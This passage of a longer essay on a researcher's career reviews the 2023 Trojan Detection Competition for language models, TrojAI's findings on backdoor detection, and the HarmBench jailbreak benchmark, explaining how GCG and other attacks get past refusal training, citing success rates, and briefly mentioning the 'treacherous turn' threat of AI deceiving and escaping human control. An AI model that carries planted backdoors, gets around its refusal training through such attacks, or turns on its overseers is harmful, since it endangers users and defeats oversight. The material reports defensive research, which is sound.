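The organisers moved to language models the following year. NeurIPS's official abstract, *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023), describes a trojan track with "thousands of trojans" and a red-teaming track, in which entrants tried to get forbidden behaviour out of a model trained to refuse. The trojan track used the 1.4- and 6.9-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, an openly available model. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, who took part, report in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) that each version contained 1,000 trojans.

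A trojan here was a pair of texts, a trigger and a target, and the model produced the target when it received the trigger. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) gave the example of an innocent sentence about investing in a technology company that made the model write a command tampering with a computer's system files. If someone had let the model run commands automatically in a terminal, typing that sentence would have done real damage.

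There were 100 targets with ten triggers each. Entrants received all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to recover the triggers for the other 80. The organisers averaged two scores. One measured how closely the model's output matched the target when it received an entrant's trigger. The other, recall, measured how closely the entrant's triggers matched the planted ones. For each target it is

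Recall = (1/|Y|) Σ_{y∈Y} max_{x∈X} BLEU(x, y)

where Y is the set of planted triggers, X is the set of submitted ones, and BLEU is a standard measure of how many words and phrases two texts share. Each planted trigger counts according to its closest match among the submissions.

Straznickas and colleagues won the track for the smaller model and came second on the larger one. They could make the models write almost any of the target malicious texts, scoring 97% and 98% on this measure. But no team exceeded 17% on recall, and random inputs scored about 14 to 16% through chance overlaps. Maloyan and colleagues also found that the best recall was comparable to that of randomly chosen sentences in the style of the known triggers. No team had found the planted triggers, yet a team could still earn an overall score of about 57%.

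Both results are possible because a language model accepts an enormous number of inputs, and many of them happen to produce a given text. A search that only tries to produce that text will stop at any of them. Even when Straznickas and colleagues started their search at a planted trigger in the smaller model, it moved to a more effective one about two-thirds of the time.

An accidental trigger shows a defender only that the model can produce the harmful text, which may also be true of a model that nobody has tampered with. It doesn't reveal what the attacker plans to type, and blocking it leaves the planted trigger working. Entrants had help that a real defender would lack, including the exact list of harmful outputs and a copy of the model from before the tampering. But Straznickas and colleagues thought it much easier to tell whether a model has a trojan than to recover its trigger. The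 2023 track did not test detection, so its poor results don't overturn the good ones from 2022.

Their one possible lead was that a search for a target's trigger went much faster if it started from a known trigger for an unrelated target, sometimes succeeding within three steps. They suspected that training had linked the trojans inside the model, but did not establish how.

### Trojan detection in 2026

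The fullest recent assessment comes from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, announced in 2019. Its teams included Di Tang and Zihao Wang, who were also among the winners of the 2022 competition. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes weight analysis as one of the two main ways to find a trojan in a finished model. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the parameters. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has a reference set of other models to compare, as in the 2022 competition. On large models, the trojan's mark is too faint to stand out, so the encouraging results for defenders applied mostly to small networks.

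The other approach, trigger inversion, works backwards from a model's behaviour to the input that triggers it. It takes far more computing power but was arguably the most successful method in the programme's own contests, especially as the models grew. The teams also found that models pick up "natural" trojans without any attacker, by learning false shortcuts such as associating cows with grass. Attackers may be able to exploit these natural trojans, which also make it harder to tell a sabotaged model from a flawed one, much as accidental triggers did in the 2023 competition.

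Reese and colleagues considered complete removal of a trojan an unsolved problem, because repairs can reduce the threat but can't guarantee that the model is clean. They were even more pessimistic about large language models, which they called a "security crisis". They considered traditional detection methods obsolete for these models because there are too many possible inputs to search, and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation rather than a fixed phrase. They recommended combining several safeguards, including checks on where data and models come from, filters while the model runs, and continuous monitoring.

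Defenders can sometimes detect trojans if they can inspect the model's internals. The trading firm Jane Street set a public challenge with three language models, each with a hidden trigger that radically changes its behaviour. In the undated post *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*, an entrant reports cracking some of them by examining the models' internals, after an approach based on prompts and activations had failed. The models were versions of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, roughly a hundred times as many as the larger model in the 2023 competition. But the entrant did not crack them all, despite knowing from the start that each model contained a trojan.

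### Forsyth's part in the competitions

Forsyth is listed last of 19 authors on the 2022 results paper, and last of 16 in the citation that the organisers supplied for the 2023 edition in the Center for AI Safety's *Starter Kit for TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023). In machine learning, the last place usually goes to a senior researcher who supervised the work. Mazeika is listed first in both. All eight competition pages on CodaLab, the site that took the entries, list Mazeika's account as the organiser, and Mazeika told entrants about the final leaderboards in *TDC 2023 Update* (2023).

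Forsyth supervised Mazeika's doctoral thesis, "Toward Managing Catastrophic AI Risks". The Siebel School's notice of the doctoral defence in March 2024, *Final Defense of Mantas Mazeika* (2024), lists Forsyth as "Co-Chair and Director of Research" and Li as a member of the committee. An adviser who puts his name to a student's work presumably thinks it worth doing, but he may not have chosen the subject or agree with every judgement in it.

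In the 2022 announcement, all eleven organisers, including Forsyth, called trojan attacks "a growing concern for the security of ML systems". In the results paper, the 19 authors defended studying evasive trojans in public, arguing that if serious undetectable attacks exist, "it would be better to know this than to be unaware".

The organisers also warned on the competition's website that future AI systems might deceive people to reach their goals, then bypass human control in a "treacherous turn" once they had enough power. They called trojans the closest existing analogue to that danger. The passage is unsigned, and its argument does not appear in the results paper that lists Forsyth as an author.

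Mazeika's interest in such risks is easier to document. Mazeika's dblp publication list includes *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Mazeika wrote with Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, but not Forsyth.

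## Jailbreaks, HarmBench and Forsyth's own words since 2017

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built on the 2023 competition's red-teaming track to create *HarmBench*, a standard test of how well language models resist jailbreaks. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before others do. Forsyth is the eleventh of the paper's 12 authors.

### How a jailbreak compares with an altered stop sign

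A language model writes its answer one token, or short piece of text, at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it, including the user's message. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so that a refusal becomes the most likely answer to such a request in its usual wording. This training doesn't erase the information already in the model, and it can't cover every possible wording. Attackers rely on luck, skill or automatic search to find inputs that get past it.

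GCG, a well-known automatic attack, works much like the fast sign method. It adds text to a harmful request and adjusts that text to lower

L = −log f(t | x)

where x is the whole input, t is the opening of an answer that complies, and f(t | x) is the probability that the model gives to that opening. Nobody can move a word by a small ε, as the fast sign method moves a pixel, so GCG has to combine the gradient with trial and error.

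In an appendix, Mazeika and colleagues explain how jailbreaks differ from the older perturbation attacks. A perturbation is a limited change that preserves the meaning of the input, whereas a jailbreak can be any text. Training against perturbations makes a model's output less sensitive to small changes, while training against jailbreaks restricts what the model will write, whatever the input. The paper, which Forsyth co-wrote with eleven other people, does not cite either of his 2017 stop-sign papers.

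The 2017 experiments suggest another difference, though Mazeika and colleagues don't discuss it. The Illinois team was less worried about physical attacks because printing, distance and angle degrade the pattern before it reaches the model. Text typed into a chatbot reaches the model unchanged. Attackers can also test inputs on the model they want to fool, and other people can copy whatever works. Someone could therefore accept every argument in the July 2017 paper and still worry about jailbreaks.

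### The 2023 red-teaming track

Entrants were given a list of specific harmful behaviours and had to find inputs that made the model produce each one. The track had separate contests for a smaller and a larger model, and CodaLab lists 128 participants for the larger one. For three months, teams could submit five times a day and see automatic scores. Mazeika told them that the final phase kept the same models but used new behaviours. Each team then had five submissions in total. These changes favoured methods that needed little manual tuning, although everyone had had months to study the models.

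According to CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023), classifier scores of the models' answers determined the top ten teams, and manual scores then determined the prizes. The manual stage was a sensible precaution, because a classifier is also a trained model and can have adversarial examples, which a team might otherwise have exploited to win.

Much of this work went into HarmBench. Mazeika and colleagues modelled its basic requests partly on the track's 99 distinct behaviours and spent several months refining the track's rules for deciding whether an attack had succeeded.

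### A common test

Researchers had published many automatic attacks by early 2024, but nobody could say which was best. Mazeika and colleagues found that earlier papers had evaluated them in at least nine ways, with different lists of behaviours and different definitions of success. Some papers searched a model's answer for certain phrases to decide whether it had refused, and even a minor setting, the length of answer they allowed, could change the attack success rate by up to 30%. Others let an attack optimise against the same judge that later scored it.

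HarmBench has 510 behaviours. Of these, 200 are plain requests, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 come with background text that the request refers to, and 110 come with an image. The behaviours cover cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, illegal drugs, misinformation, harassment and other harms. The team used GPT-4 to summarise the usage policies of four AI companies, then wrote the behaviours by hand and removed those that many people would request for good reasons.

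They added the background texts to make the requests more realistic and to test for help that a search engine can't give. One author spent ten minutes on Google looking for answers to 20 behaviours from each of three lists, and found them for 50% and 55% of the behaviours on two older lists and for none of HarmBench's contextual ones. The test was very small and the author knew which list was theirs, but the gap is large.

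For a behaviour y, an attack method g and a model f, the attack success rate is

ASR(y, g, f) = (1/N) Σᵢ c(f_T(xᵢ), y)

Here x₁ to x_N are the inputs that the method produces, and f_T(xᵢ) is the model's answer to the i-th input, up to T tokens (512 in HarmBench). The judge c returns 1 if the answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The model always picks the most likely next token, so each input has one fixed answer. Chatbots usually vary their answers, so a real attacker can try the same input again, and the score may understate what a persistent attacker can do.

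### The judge

For most behaviours, the judge is a version of Meta's Llama 2 that the team trained to reproduce GPT-4's classifications. It agreed with human labels on 93.2% of about 600 answers, compared with 88.4% for an earlier judge based on GPT-4 and 69.9% for phrase matching. It also correctly classified 95.7% of answers that open with a refusal and then comply, compared with 45.2% for phrase matching. For copyright, a separate program checks whether the answer contains the protected text.

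An error rate of about 7% is high enough to hide small differences between attacks. But the judge seems to classify outright refusals well. When the team gave the smallest Llama 2 model the 200 standard requests without any attack, the judge recorded no successes. Its mistakes are probably mostly on answers that are harder to classify, and it agreed with people less often on contextual behaviours, at 90.5%.

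HarmBench counts an attack as successful if the model clearly tries to do what the request asks, even if, for example, the malicious code it writes doesn't run. This is a reasonable way to test refusals, because it stops a model from looking safe merely through incompetence. But it makes the success rate a poor measure of how much harm the answers could do. A model that refused every request, including harmless ones, would also get a perfect score, so HarmBench needs to be paired with a test of usefulness.

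### Eighteen attacks on 33 models

The team tested 18 attack methods on 33 models, including a model that they had trained themselves. Some methods need access to the model's weights, as GCG does. In others, a second language model keeps rewriting the request in response to the target's answers. The team also tried jailbreak templates that people had shared online, attacks hidden in images, and the plain request as a baseline. The success rates below are percentages for text behaviours:

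| Model | Plain request | Shared templates | Rewriting by a second model (PAIR) | Inputs developed against GPT-4 (TAP-Transfer) | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9.3 | 7.8 | 32.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.8 | 2.2 | 14.5 | 16.3 | 37.5 |
| Vicuna 13B | 19.8 | 40.0 | 47.5 | 62.1 | 67.0 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 21.0 | 11.3 | 39.3 | 54.8 | not run |
| Claude 2 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 4.8 | 0.8 | not run |

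Mazeika and colleagues concluded that no attack works on every model and no model resists every attack. The first claim is clearly right. AutoDAN, which evolves human-written jailbreaks, succeeded 52.7% of the time on average but only 0.5% on the smallest Llama 2.

The second half is less certain. It holds for the open models, but no attack had a success rate above 4.8% against Claude 2. The team could not switch off the filters in Anthropic's service, and without Claude's weights they could not run GCG directly on it. To save money, they also used Mixtral, an open model, in place of the closed models that some attacks normally use. The low scores might therefore reflect a robust model, good filters or weak attacks.

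HarmBench also found no link between size and resistance to attack within six families of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, though earlier work had suggested that larger models were harder to attack. GCG succeeded on 32.5%, 30.0% and 37.5% of attempts against the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2. Training mattered far more than size. GCG succeeded on 67.0% of attempts against Vicuna 13B, which was built from Llama 2, more than twice the rate for Llama 2 13B. Size did matter for copyright requests, probably because small models can't reproduce long texts from memory. The largest Qwen model complied with 26% of plain copyright requests and the smallest with 4%.

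The most worrying result was that, without any attack, models complied most often with the contextual requests, the tasks for which a search engine was least useful. They complied with 46.2% of these on average, compared with 23.9% of standard requests. For the June 2023 version of GPT-4, the figures were 52% and 10%.

Lists of known jailbreaks quickly became outdated. Shared templates worked 24.5% of the time on the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and 2.8% of the time on the November version. But the model had not simply become safer, because its compliance with harmful requests made without a jailbreak rose from 21.3% to 33.0% over the same period.

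All these scores are for models that companies have long since replaced, so they don't show how well a current model would do. HarmBench's main comparison also left out filters and other safeguards around a model, because a fair test of each one requires an attack designed for it. It therefore measures only part of a commercial chatbot's protection.

The benchmark has outlasted its first results. The 2026 paper *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* calls it "especially valuable for iterative safety training" because researchers can use it to develop attacks and defences together. Hugging Face's undated listing, *Classifiers for red teaming evaluation in HarmBench*, shows about 13,500 downloads for the main judge and 41 for the version that handles images.

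### R2D2, a defence trained on moving targets

The team's own defence, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense or R2D2, trains a model against GCG while GCG adapts to the model. The obstacle is speed, since GCG needs about 20 minutes to produce one attack on a model with 7 billion parameters, using a single A100, a data-centre chip. R2D2 saves time by keeping a pool of 180 attacks and improving them a little at a time:

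1. Draw eight attacks from the pool and run five steps of GCG on each against the current model.
2. Compute two losses for each attack. The first, −log(1 − f(t | x)), falls as the model becomes less likely to start complying. The second, −log f(r | x), falls as it becomes more likely to give a fixed refusal r.
3. Add the usual loss from training on ordinary conversations, which is there to keep the model useful, and update the weights.
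4. After every 50 updates, reset 20% of the pool so that the attacks stay varied.

The full run of 500 updates took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 chip-hours. Creating eight attacks from scratch for each update, 4,000 in all, would have taken more than 1,300 chip-hours at 20 minutes per attack.

The natural comparison is Zephyr, a model built from the same base without R2D2. These are the attack success rates for text behaviours, in percent:

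| Attack | Zephyr | With R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 65.8 | 14.2 |
| Shared templates | 66.0 | 13.6 |
| GCG | 69.5 | 5.5 |
| AutoDAN | 75.0 | 17.0 |
| PAIR | 58.8 | 48.0 |
| TAP, a branching version of PAIR | 66.5 | 60.8 |

R2D2 resisted GCG far better than any other model on which the team ran the attack directly, but its advantage was much smaller against attacks in which a second model rewrites the request. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested training on several kinds of attack at once. TAP still found jailbreaks for most behaviours, so GCG's failure evidently doesn't mean that none exist. Forsyth's SafetyNet had a similar weakness against attacks that did not follow its gradients directly.

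Zephyr is also a weak baseline, because its developers had not trained it to avoid harmful answers. Some of the improvement may come from teaching the model to refuse at all, which training with less compute could do. Even after R2D2, the model complied with 48% of contextual requests when nobody attacked it.

It is uncertain how much the defence reduces the model's quality. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation and general knowledge scored out of ten, the R2D2 model got 6.0 and Mistral 7B Instruct, another model from the same base, got 6.5. The team took this as a sign that R2D2 largely preserves performance. A comparison with Zephyr, their baseline for safety, would have shown the reduction more directly.

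### Forsyth in his own voice

There is little evidence of what Forsyth himself has thought about attacks since 2017. HarmBench calls the malicious use of language models a growing concern and its prevention an important research problem, but Forsyth is one of 12 authors, and Mazeika is the first author and the contact for questions. Forsyth's textbook *Applied Machine Learning* (2019), which he wrote alone, teaches neural networks with a particular emphasis on classifying images, the technology behind the stop-sign dispute.

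Forsyth talks about image generators in the profile by Wranovics, which the university published in October 2025 when he won an award for computer vision research. He describes getting information from them about their own pictures that is hard to learn in other ways, and using them to change the lighting in a scene. He also calls them "fantastically stupid" about simple geometry and says newer work suggests the fault is "profoundly woven into the fabric of the generator", for reasons nobody knows.

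The profile doesn't mention trojans or jailbreaks. Given the occasion, that is weak evidence of indifference, but it does show what he chose to talk about. He was still looking for ways models fail, this time without an attacker. *David A. Forsyth*, an online list of his publications, includes a 2024 paper on the subject whose title ends "Generative Models Don't know Projective Geometry...for Now". The October 2017 paper includes a similar hedge, "(currently)".

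ML Anthology lists seven publications by Forsyth from 2025 and 2026, and none has a title about trojans or jailbreaks. Five are on vision and graphics, one is on privacy, and one is on data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour back to its training data. He was still interested in cars, since the longer list includes *Sim-on-Wheels*, a 2023 paper on simulation for self-driving.

Yuzheng Hu is the first author of the privacy and data attribution papers, and Mazeika is the first author of the papers on model theft, trojans and jailbreaks. Forsyth's work outside vision seems to follow the interests of particular co-authors, which is a reason not to treat the security papers as his own research programme.
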